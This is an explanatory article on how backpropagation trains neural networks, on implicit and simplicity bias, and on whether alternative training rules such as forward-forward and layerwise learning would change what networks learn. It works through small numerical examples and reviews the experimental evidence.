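# Alternatives to backpropagation and what they would change about learned systems

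## How backpropagation trains a network, and what implicit bias means

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each adjustable number in an artificial neural network should change to reduce the network's errors. Engineers use it with gradient descent, which changes those numbers in many small steps. Almost every large network in use today, including language models, is trained this way. Some other training methods copy ideas about the brain, some suit unusual hardware, and some don't use gradients at all. These alternatives matter for more than cost and speed, because theorists have mostly studied networks trained by gradient descent. Claims that networks favour simple solutions, or that chance events in a training run matter little, come from that research and might not hold for networks trained differently. Arguments about which goals an AI system would acquire in training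 often rely on these claims.

A neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The neuron's output is called its activity. Running an input through all the layers is called the forward pass. Training changes only the weights.

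Training a network requires a loss function, which measures how badly the network does by turning the gap between its output and the desired output, or target, into a single number. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight alone increases. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. When the slopes are computed from a random batch of training examples instead of the whole set, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

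One could measure the slopes by nudging a single weight and rerunning the network, but that takes a separate forward pass for every weight. Backpropagation gets them all at once from the chain rule of calculus: if one quantity affects another only through intermediate steps, its slope is the product of the slopes along the way. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, set out the result for a layered network. The slope for a weight equals the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, times an error signal δ at the neuron that receives it. At the output, δ follows directly from the loss. For a neuron i in an earlier layer,

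δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) · Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ

where zᵢ is the neuron's summed input, φ′ is the slope of the activation function at that point, and wₖᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron k in the next layer. The backward pass computes these signals from the last layer to the first. Each one serves all the weights that lead into its neuron, so the whole gradient costs about as much as one more forward pass.

Backpropagation is one of several solutions to the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each weight contributed to an error or a reward. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) compares this problem to asking which moves in a game of chess did most to win or lose it.

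### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the whole procedure has two layers with one neuron each and no activation function, so its output is y = w2·w1·x. In this example, the only training input is x = 1, with target 2. The weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and the loss is ½(y − target)².

1. Forward pass: the first layer gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. The loss is ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5.
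2. Error at the output: the slope of the loss with respect to y is y − target = −1.
3. Slope for w2: the error −1 times the incoming activity 0.5 gives −0.5.
4. Slope for w1: the error travels back through w2 and becomes −1 × 2 = −2. Multiplied by the input 1, it stays at −2.
5. Update: with a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05. The output is now 1.435 and the loss about 0.16.

The first weight moves four times as far as the second because its slope is proportional to w2, the larger weight. More steps bring the output to 2. But the loss is zero for every pair of weights whose product is 2, and there are infinitely many such pairs, including (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0.1, 20).

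Which pair does training reach? Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, solve this case in general form. They use gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write e for target − y. Then w1 changes at the rate e·w2 and w2 at the rate e·w1, so the squares w1² and w2² both change at the rate 2·e·w1·w2. Their difference never changes. In the example w2² − w1² starts at 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and stays there, and together with the condition w1·w2 = 2 this fixes the end point:

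w2² = (3.75 + √(3.75² + 4·2²)) / 2 ≈ 4.62, and w1² ≈ 0.87.

Training therefore ends near (0.93, 2.15). From a start at (1, 1), where the difference is zero, it would end near (1.41, 1.41). With steps of ordinary size, the law holds only approximately. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference in the first run falls to about 3.71 after one update, and that run ends near (0.94, 2.14).

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves a version of the law for a broad class of deep networks, in which gradient flow preserves, at every neuron, the difference between the squared size of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing ones. The law does not always determine where training ends. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) replace the two numbers with two-by-two matrices and find that the conserved quantities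 leave a one-dimensional family of possible end points. In real training, the law is approximate and can weaken over time. When they trained a small language model with plain SGD for 20,000 updates, most of the quantities that gradient flow conserves in theory drifted less than comparison quantities that it does not conserve, but in parts of two layers this held only for the first 5,000 updates.

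### Implicit bias, simplicity bias and path dependence

The loss does not favour (0.93, 2.15) over (1, 2), so the starting point and the update rule determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is this tendency of a training procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces it to the training algorithm, the initialization, the parameterization (how the weights combine into a function) and the training path. It uses the term only for preferences that arise without an explicit penalty in the objective. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022), implicit bias is of interest because gradient-based training tends to find solutions that do well on new data, even though large networks often have far more weights than training examples and most solutions that fit those examples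 do badly on new data.

In the two-weight network, every pair of weights that fits the data computes the same function, y = 2x. Usually, the map from weight settings to functions (the parameter-function map) takes settings that fit the data to different functions. For example, suppose the model is y = a·p + b·q, with two inputs p and q, and the only training example is p = q = 1 with target 2. Any a and b that add up to 2 will fit. Gradient descent from zero raises both equally and stops at a = b = 1, which predicts 1 for the new input p = 1, q = 0. The setting a = 2, b = 0 fits just as well but predicts 2. Vardi gives the general rule for linear regression: gradient flow ends at the fitting solution nearest to its start. This rule depends on the parameterization. In the two-weight network, gradient flow from (0.5, 2) ends close to the nearest fitting pair, about (0.92, 2.18), but not exactly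 at it.

Simplicity bias is an implicit bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length: the bits needed to write down the function, plus the bits needed to write down the training labels with its help. Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. Water in the background is easy to detect and usually gives the right answer, so with little data the bias favours a rule based on the background. As data accumulate, correcting that rule's mistakes takes more and more bits, until a more complex rule based on the bird itself gives a shorter total description. Simplicity bias can therefore hurt as well as help, because the background rule fails on a water bird standing on land. The bias need not come from gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*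 (2026) notes that common ways of building and initializing networks already skew them towards simple functions.

Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to details of the training run, such as the random seed or the order of the data. The two-weight network has no path dependence by this definition, because its starting weights affect its final weights but not the function it computes. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* discusses the implications for AI safety. If path dependence is high, a test halfway through training is a better guide to the finished model and early corrections are more likely to last, but two laboratories with nearly the same recipe may get models that generalize differently. If it is low, researchers can reason about the outcome from training's general bias toward some functions over others, without studying the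 history of the run, but a late reorganization of the network may erase whatever an early test found.

### Why people look for alternatives

Backpropagation suits the hardware it runs on, which is a large practical advantage. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) attributes part of its dominance to graphics processors, which excel at the large batches of matrix multiplication that make up most of its computation. The reasons for seeking alternatives come mostly from what the backward pass requires.

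Backpropagation requires memory because a network has to store every layer's activities from the forward pass until the error signal returns. In the example, the slope for w2 used the stored activity 0.5. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) describes how this storage grows with the depth and width of the network and with the batch size. It also describes how the backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass has ended, and how layers cannot compute their parts of the backward pass independently without some approximation.

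Backpropagation also requires the forward weights. The slope for w1 used the value of w2, and in general errors travel back through the same connections that carried the signal forward. Researchers call this weight transport. Software handles it easily, but according to *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026), a dedicated chip needs a separate backward data path, memory that it can also read in transposed order, and strict synchronization between the forward and backward phases. Analog devices give another reason to seek alternatives. Some compute by letting a physical system settle into a low-energy state, and Montanari and colleagues describe a training method that gets the gradient from the settling process itself, with no backward circuit.

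The chain rule cannot produce a useful gradient for some networks. A neuron that either fires or stays silent has a slope of zero almost everywhere and no slope at its threshold. Researchers usually train networks of these spiking neurons with a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute for the missing slope. The same problem occurs when the score comes from something without usable slopes, such as a program that checks whether an answer is right.

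The oldest motive for seeking alternatives to backpropagation is doubt that brains learn this way. Etter lists the objections: synapses generally carry signals one way and there is no evidence of matching return connections, no known mechanism computes exact gradients or derives each layer's error from the output of the whole network, and brains do not separate learning from acting. These objections led to interest in local learning rules, which change a weight using only information available at that weight or layer.

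Al Mubasher and Awad group most of these complaints under six assumptions that an alternative might drop: weight transport, a global error signal, locked updates, exact gradients, stored activities, and unrolling networks with memory through time. No family of methods in their survey drops all six while keeping the scale and generality of backpropagation.

### Four kinds of alternative

A list of the backpropagation assumptions that an alternative drops is useful to engineers and neuroscientists. For predicting what kind of network the alternative will produce, it is more useful to know how its learning rule relates to backpropagation's gradient. Al Mubasher and Awad record both. An alternative may do any of the following.

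- (a) Compute the same gradient another way. Equilibrium propagation lets a network settle twice, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the target, and obtains the gradient from the difference. The match is exact in the limit of a very small nudge.
- (b) Follow an approximate direction. Feedback alignment sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own.
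- (c) Optimize a different objective. Forward-forward learning gives each layer a score of its own, called goodness, and trains the layer to score high on real data and low on false data.
- (d) Search differently. Evolution strategies perturb all the weights at random, score the perturbed copies, and move towards the perturbations that scored better.

Some methods fit more than one of the four categories. Predictive coding, which lets activities settle before changing the weights, yields the exact gradient under special conditions and an approximation otherwise. Evolution strategies optimize the average score over perturbed copies of the network, which is a slightly different objective from the score of the unperturbed network. Al Mubasher and Awad classify Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, as gradient-free, whereas Montanari and colleagues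 derive its simplest form as gradient descent on an energy function. A learned optimizer, an update rule found by training or search, could belong to any of the four.

Claims about gradient descent carry over most directly to (a). A method that produces the same gradient at every step, from the same start and on the same data, moves the weights along the same path, so the theorems about that path still hold, including the constant 3.75. This assumes it also uses the gradient in the same way. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step based on its recent gradients. Both rely on backpropagation, yet SGD showed a simplicity bias in settings where Adam learned a richer set of features.

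The other kinds of alternative have to be examined rule by rule, as the two-weight network suggests. The argument that w2² − w1² stays constant depends on using the exact slopes, so a rule that follows an approximate direction can reach zero loss at a different pair of weights. Under a different objective, the weights may settle where w1·w2 is not 2. Random perturbations can move the weights along the curve of fitting pairs, where the loss is flat, as well as towards it.

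## Whether simplicity bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to compute simple functions. Gradient descent might steer the weights towards simple solutions, or the architecture (the arrangement of layers and activation functions) might make simple solutions so common that almost any rule that fits the data will find one. A network trained by another rule could lose a bias that comes from gradient descent, but it should keep most of a bias that comes from the architecture.

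### The case for the training rule

Vardi describes a common belief that gradient-based training causes the bias towards solutions that generalize well. The clearest proof concerns linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a flat boundary can separate two classes, SGD converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example (recounted in Peleg and Hein, 2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*).

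The model y = a·p + b·q, trained on a single example at p = q = 1, shows how this happens. The sign of y determines the class, and the example belongs to the positive class, so every setting with a + b > 0 is correct. The boundary lies at distance (a + b)/√(a² + b²) from the example, which is 1 for a = 2, b = 0 and reaches its maximum of about 1.41 when a = b. The usual classification loss, log(1 + e^(−y)), keeps falling as y grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps raising a and b by equal amounts. From a start at (2, 0), a − b stays at 2 while a + b grows without limit, so the direction of the weights turns towards a = b and the starting point eventually stops mattering, unlike in regression. The direction turns slowly because a + b grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

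*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists related findings that gradient descent favours small weights under a squared loss and that, in linear networks, it favours low-rank matrices, which have few independent directions.

Another bias comes from the size of the steps. Barrett and Dherin found in 2020 that gradient descent with step size τ behaves, to a good approximation, like gradient flow on a slightly different objective, which Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) set out in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*:

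loss + (τ/4)·|gradient|²

The factor of one quarter follows from a short calculation, in which g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes.

1. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −τg.
2. Gradient flow over a time τ moves them by −τg + (τ²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way.
3. Adding c·|g|² to the loss changes the flow's movement by −2cτHg.
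4. This cancels the extra term in step 2 if c = τ/4.

In the two-weight network, this penalty pulls the weights towards balance, because the squared gradient, e²(w1² + w2²), is smallest for a given product w1·w2 when the weights are equal in size. The penalty accounts for the drop in w2² − w1² from 3.75 to 3.71 in the first update. Each step multiplies this difference by 1 − τ²e², which is 0.99 at the start. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it is the same for all solutions that fit perfectly, but it still affects which of them training reaches.

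With random batches, the penalty averages the squared gradient over the batches, so it favours regions where every batch has a small gradient over regions where the batches' gradients merely cancel out. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive similar penalties for SGD with momentum, which adds a decaying memory of past gradients to each step. They find that Adam's memory of past gradients can instead push training towards steeper regions, depending on the batch size, so the sign of this bias can change even among optimizers that use backpropagation.

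Batch noise may also lead to flat minima, solutions where the loss rises slowly as the weights move. Geiping and colleagues cite experiments by Keskar and colleagues in which training with large batches, and so with less noise, ended in sharper minima and generalized worse. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) offers an explanation. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and constant over time, SGD would resemble random sampling of low-loss weights, and more of the samples would fall in broad minima. Real batch noise is far from equal in all directions, but to the extent that the explanation is right, SGD acts more like a random sampler and more of the simplicity bias comes from the architecture.

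Flatness is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. In the two-weight network, the curvature of the loss at a fitting pair is w1² + w2² in the steepest direction. The pairs (1.41, 1.41) and (0.1, 20) both compute y = 2x, but the curvature is 4 at the first and about 400 at the second.

The best-known demonstration that simplicity bias can do harm, as in the water-bird example, used SGD. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues gave networks inputs containing a simple feature and a complex one, either of which was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied almost exclusively on the simple feature. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that tests on held-out data can miss this kind of shortcut. These findings are about networks trained with SGD, so showing that SGD is the cause would require comparing these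 networks with ones found in another way.

### The case for the architecture

One can study the architecture alone by drawing weights at random and looking at the resulting functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough that the possible functions can be counted. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them.

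A few functions came up again and again in the 10 billion random draws. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(88.7·r), so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If the law holds for all the functions, their probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple in that a standard compression method could shorten their 128-bit strings a great deal. The researchers also give a theoretical upper limit on a function's probability, 2^(−aK + b), where K approximates the length of its shortest description and a and b are constants that depend on the network.

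Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights at random instead of training networks, so they had to assume that SGD picks roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labellings are possible, but the same few tens accounted for 90% of the runs and 90% of the probability under random sampling of networks that fit the training data. Average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD was no more accurate than random sampling in this experiment.

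The weak point is how the researchers obtained the random sample. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein object that such results do not transfer to practical networks.

A different experiment, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), changed the architecture's bias but kept the optimizer the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem, with tanh activations, for which larger random starting weights weaken the bias towards simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with weaker bias fitted the training inputs perfectly but did much worse on the test inputs,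 and SGD could not compensate for the weaker bias. Even these networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but that was too little because the number of functions roughly doubles with every added bit of description. This is good causal evidence, but it concerns the starting weights as much as the network's layout, and "architecture" in this debate usually covers both.

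Geiping and colleagues removed the batch noise from SGD by computing every gradient on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard image network, ResNet-18, still reached 95.68% accuracy, comparable with a strong SGD baseline. Default full-batch training did worse, so they used more steps, strict limits on the size of the gradient, and an explicit penalty modelled on the implicit one. The experiment shows that batch noise is unnecessary, but it still uses gradient descent. It also suggests that the implicit penalty contributes to accuracy, since training had to include a substitute for it.

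*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a broader comparison, in which an image network trained with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods generalized far better than a linear model every time. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and used searches with no gradient at all:

- Guess-and-check draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise throws it away.
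- Pattern search changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that lower the loss.
- Random greedy search adds noise to all the weights and keeps the result if the loss falls.

Chiang and colleagues found that networks trained on few examples without gradient descent reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a far larger volume of weight space than those that don't, and that SGD finds them mainly for this reason.

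### Tests that separate the two

A network with the common ReLU activation function, which passes positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, can lower its loss by scaling up its weights without changing any of its classifications. Chiang and colleagues therefore compared networks with equal normalized loss, which corrects for the size of the weights. In that comparison, SGD and guess-and-check had similar test errors.

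Peleg and Hein repeated the work and found a problem in the SGD runs. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce extreme outputs, so once the network classifies the training examples correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny, and SGD nearly stops while the margin is still narrow. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because the scale of the weights does not affect which class such a network chooses. When SGD started from networks that guess-and-check had already found, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. With this little data, the best solutions occupy a small part of the region of weights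 that fit the training examples, but SGD still reaches them.

They also varied network size, from 269 weights to 43,746 for the digit images. Wider networks generalized better under SGD and about the same under guess-and-check, so the gain from width comes from SGD. Deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check and the same or worse under SGD, which suggests that the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

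The results of Mingard and colleagues and those of Peleg and Hein look contradictory, but one set comes from 10,000 training images and the other from at most a few dozen. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* explores the range in between. Its networks have between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, almost all of which can only be +1 or −1, so that in principle one could count the networks with any given accuracy. Since direct counting is hopeless, the researchers estimated the counts with a random walk:

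1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the accuracy on training and test images.
2. Accept the change always if the new pair of accuracies looks rarer than the old one, and only sometimes if it looks commoner.
3. Raise the estimated count for the pair at which the walk now stands, and repeat.

When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks at each pair. The commonest test accuracy among networks with no training errors is what random sampling would deliver. For the smallest of the three networks, it compares with full-batch gradient training as follows (Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothes):

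| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap shrinks with more data here and in most of the other comparisons, so the researchers concluded that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce. But the shrinking depends partly on measuring the gap as a difference in error rates rather than a ratio. On MNIST, the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. It would be rash to conclude from these numbers that the optimizer would stop mattering with enough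 data.

Methods borrowed from physics have given results more favourable to random sampling. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that typical networks that fit the training data had very high test accuracy on the small task of separating the arms of a spiral. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes work published by Yang and colleagues in 2026, in which typical fitting networks matched or beat carefully tuned SGD on many tasks, although in one case the advantage disappeared in wide networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume of parameter space around a trained network. This volume was smaller for networks that overfit and for those deliberately trained to generalize badly. The estimates are rough and may only correlate with the true volume.

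Theory now covers ordinary continuous weights too. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d also explains the data, then with high probability the large network's error rate on new examples is at most about w·d·W·D/n, leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one in very many ways, because only the weights that lead into the working neurons need particular values and the rest can vary almost freely. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, w·d·W·D is 300,000, while the network has about nine million weights. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

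There is also a counterexample from theory. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a product of matrices fills in missing entries of a table, and proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as more matrices are multiplied. Peleg and Hein found that width had no effect and depth hurt, while *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* found that width helped, so it is still unsettled how the architecture's own bias depends on size.

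### Why random sampling stays small

In a two-class problem, a random function has a one in two chance of labeling each example correctly. It fits 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and 32 examples about once in four billion. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance is one in 10³⁰. Networks can fit the examples more often than this because of their bias, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is why Peleg and Hein kept to two classes and very small training sets. The random walk doesn't rely on drawing a network that happens to fit, but it has to measure accuracy on the whole training and test sets after every proposed change. The longest run in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walker, for 600 training images and a network small enough to run on a phone.

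No one has therefore compared gradient descent with true random sampling on a large language model, or on any task where a network has to learn many skills at once. The experiments also mostly measure test accuracy on data like the training data, and networks with the same test accuracy can still differ in other ways. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks sampled by a physics-based method and networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, both learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock). After both had memorized some noisy new data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks scored about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, meaning they used more independent directions.

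### What "simple" means in each result

Researchers on both sides speak of simplicity but measure different things.

| Sense of "simple" | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short description: a short rule or compressed string gives the outputs | Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard and colleagues on the inbuilt razor | The architecture, including starting weights |
| Low frequency: the output rarely changes when the input changes a little | Mingard and colleagues on SGD as a sampler, who counted test images close to a change of label | Mostly the architecture |
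| Low rank: the weight matrices use few independent directions | Proofs for linear networks; the comparison in *The Grokked Illusion* | Gradient-based training |
| Few input features: the output depends on a small part of the input | Shah and colleagues | Undecided, since they studied only trained networks |

These senses of simplicity can conflict. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of inputs are on" has a short description, but its output changes whenever any one input changes, so its frequency is as high as possible. The identity matrix is easy to describe but has full rank. In the regression version of y = a·p + b·q, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights rather than one that uses only one feature. A large margin is also a separate property, so Soudry's theorem does not imply a short description.

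Simplicity in any of these senses helps only if the true pattern is simple in the same sense. Mingard and colleagues found that all their networks did badly on complex targets. The data can also shape the bias of gradient descent. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for two-layer networks, and these guarantees improve when the data lie in low-dimensional regions.

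### What to expect from other training rules

If a rule other than gradient descent trained a standard network, from standard starting weights, until it fit the same labels, the evidence suggests that the network would still tend towards functions with short descriptions. The architecture's bias towards these functions spans dozens of orders of magnitude, and a training rule would need a strong bias of its own to overcome it. Such biases are possible. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment in which added "attack" data raised a standard network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%, so training can reach bad solutions. However, a rule with no particular bias towards those solutions should usually not find them.

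A different learning rule may still reduce accuracy. Random sampling has no bias beyond the architecture's, so the accuracy gap between it and gradient training gives a rough idea of the loss. That gap was around 13 points in Peleg and Hein's two-digit task, and between 5 and 30 in the binary networks under full-batch training. A rule that roughly follows the gradient should lose less, though no one has measured this by the same method. There is weaker evidence that wide margins, balanced layers and low rank arise outside gradient descent, and each new rule needs its own test for them. Evolution strategies, for instance, favour flat regions for a different reason from gradient descent.

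The prediction is weakest for rules that change the objective. Volume arguments are based on counting the networks that fit the training labels. A method that gives each layer its own score selects networks by that score instead, and those networks may have a different mix of functions. A rule that needs unusual activation functions or large starting weights could also weaken the architecture's bias directly, as in the tanh networks. For arguments about scheming that rest on simplicity, what "simplicity" means matters as much as the training rule. The best evidence for a bias that survives a change of rule is about input-output functions with short descriptions, and it comes from networks with seven inputs and small image classifiers.

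## Forward-forward learning and other layer-by-layer objectives

Forward-forward learning, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022, replaces the single loss of backpropagation with a separate loss for each layer. The network makes two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data, and no backward pass. A layer can therefore update as soon as it has computed its activities, and the network does not need to store them.

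### How forward-forward learning works

Krutsylo (2025), in *Scalable Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes the version for labelled images:

1. Write the correct label into an image to make a positive example. With ten classes, the first ten pixels become nine zeros and a one, and the position of the one gives the class.
2. Write a wrong label into an image to make a negative example.
3. Run both examples through the first layer. The layer's goodness g is the sum of the squares of its neurons' activities.
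4. Adjust the layer's weights so that g rises above a threshold θ for the positive example and falls below it for the negative one.
5. Rescale the list of activities to a standard length, pass it to the next layer, and repeat from step 3.

*Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that without the rescaling, the next layer could tell positive from negative examples by the length of its input alone, so it would probably learn little that is new. Another version of the algorithm needs no labels and uses corrupted images as the negative data.

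To classify a new image, the user writes each possible label into it in turn, adds up the goodness of the layers for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes this procedure. Ten classes therefore take ten forward passes.

*The Trifecta* (2023) gives the loss for one layer, here for a single pair of examples with goodness g⁺ and g⁻:

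loss = log(1 + e^(θ − g⁺)) + log(1 + e^(g⁻ − θ))

Each term is close to zero when the goodness is well on the correct side of the threshold and grows steadily as the goodness moves to the wrong side.

### One update with numbers

Take a layer with one neuron and three inputs: p for the image, and a and b for the labels A and B. The only training image has p = 1 and belongs to class A, so the positive example is (1, 1, 0) and the negative one is (1, 0, 1). All three weights start at 0.5, and θ is 1.

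1. The neuron's activity is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for both examples, so both have a goodness of 1. The loss is log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to goodness is −0.5 for the positive example and +0.5 for the negative one.
3. The slope of goodness with respect to a weight is 2 × activity × input, which is 2 wherever the input is 1. The positive example therefore contributes −1 to the slopes for p and a, and the negative example contributes +1 to those for p and b.
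4. The total slopes are 0, −1 and +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The goodness is now 1.21 for the positive example and 0.81 for the negative one, and the loss is about 1.20.

The weight for the image doesn't change because p is the same in both examples. With only one image, the label alone determines whether the two match. If the data also include images with p = 0 that belong to class B, each label is correct for some images and wrong for others, so the layer has to detect whether image and label match. Two neurons can do this, one computing p − b and the other b − p, with negative sums set to zero. Their goodness is 1 for every match and 0 for every mismatch.

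Forward-forward learning still uses gradient descent, but on each layer's own loss. The error signal δ for a neuron depends only on the neuron's own activity and the layer's goodness, whereas in backpropagation δ for a neuron in an earlier layer is a sum over the neurons of the next layer. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for a variant with the goal reversed, in which matching pairs should produce little activity. The change in a weight is the product of three factors: the activity of the sending neuron, a term for the activity of the receiving neuron, and a gate shared by the whole layer. The paper describes this as a gated Hebbian rule. Because the gate depends on the layer's summed activity, the rule is local to a layer but not to a single connection.

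The result makes it less surprising that forward-forward learning can work without the gradient. Krutsylo's *The Hebbian Forward-Forward Algorithm* replaces the gradient with a plain Hebbian update switched and scaled by goodness. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method matched the accuracy of standard forward-forward learning and trained faster, though backpropagation still did better.

Forward-forward learning needs suitable negative data, which is easy to make for classes but not for continuous targets such as prices. In *FFR*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore make groups of neurons within a layer compete to represent different ranges of the target. They report 98.5% of backpropagation's accuracy on average over six regression tasks. Labels encoded in a few pixels can also be too faint a signal, because, as Krutsylo notes, changing a few pixels often has little effect deep inside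 a convolutional network, the standard design for images.

### Other objectives for single layers

Training layers separately is older than forward-forward learning. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) attach a small classifier to the first layer, train the two together, freeze the layer, and repeat the process with the next layer. Researchers call this greedy because each layer is trained to reduce its own classifier's error, without regard to later layers. Under mild conditions, training error cannot rise from one stage to the next, since a new layer could at worst copy its input. When the classifiers had hidden layers of their own, the method matched end-to-end training of an 11-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

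A network that improves steadily may still perform worse than it would with joint training. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split a 32-layer network into modules, each with its own classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10. Test error was 7.4% with one module (ordinary backpropagation), 10.3% with two, 16.1% with four and 24.6% with sixteen.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. The greedy networks were well ahead of the end-to-end network after the first module but improved little from there. The researchers also estimated how much information each layer kept by reconstructing the image from its activities and by training a stronger classifier on them. The end-to-end network gradually discarded details of the image but kept the information needed to identify the class. The greedy networks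 lost both kinds of information in their first few modules. An early module has too little capacity to use all the relevant information, and its own loss does not reward keeping the rest for later modules. Adding a reward for preserving the input brought accuracy close to that of end-to-end training.

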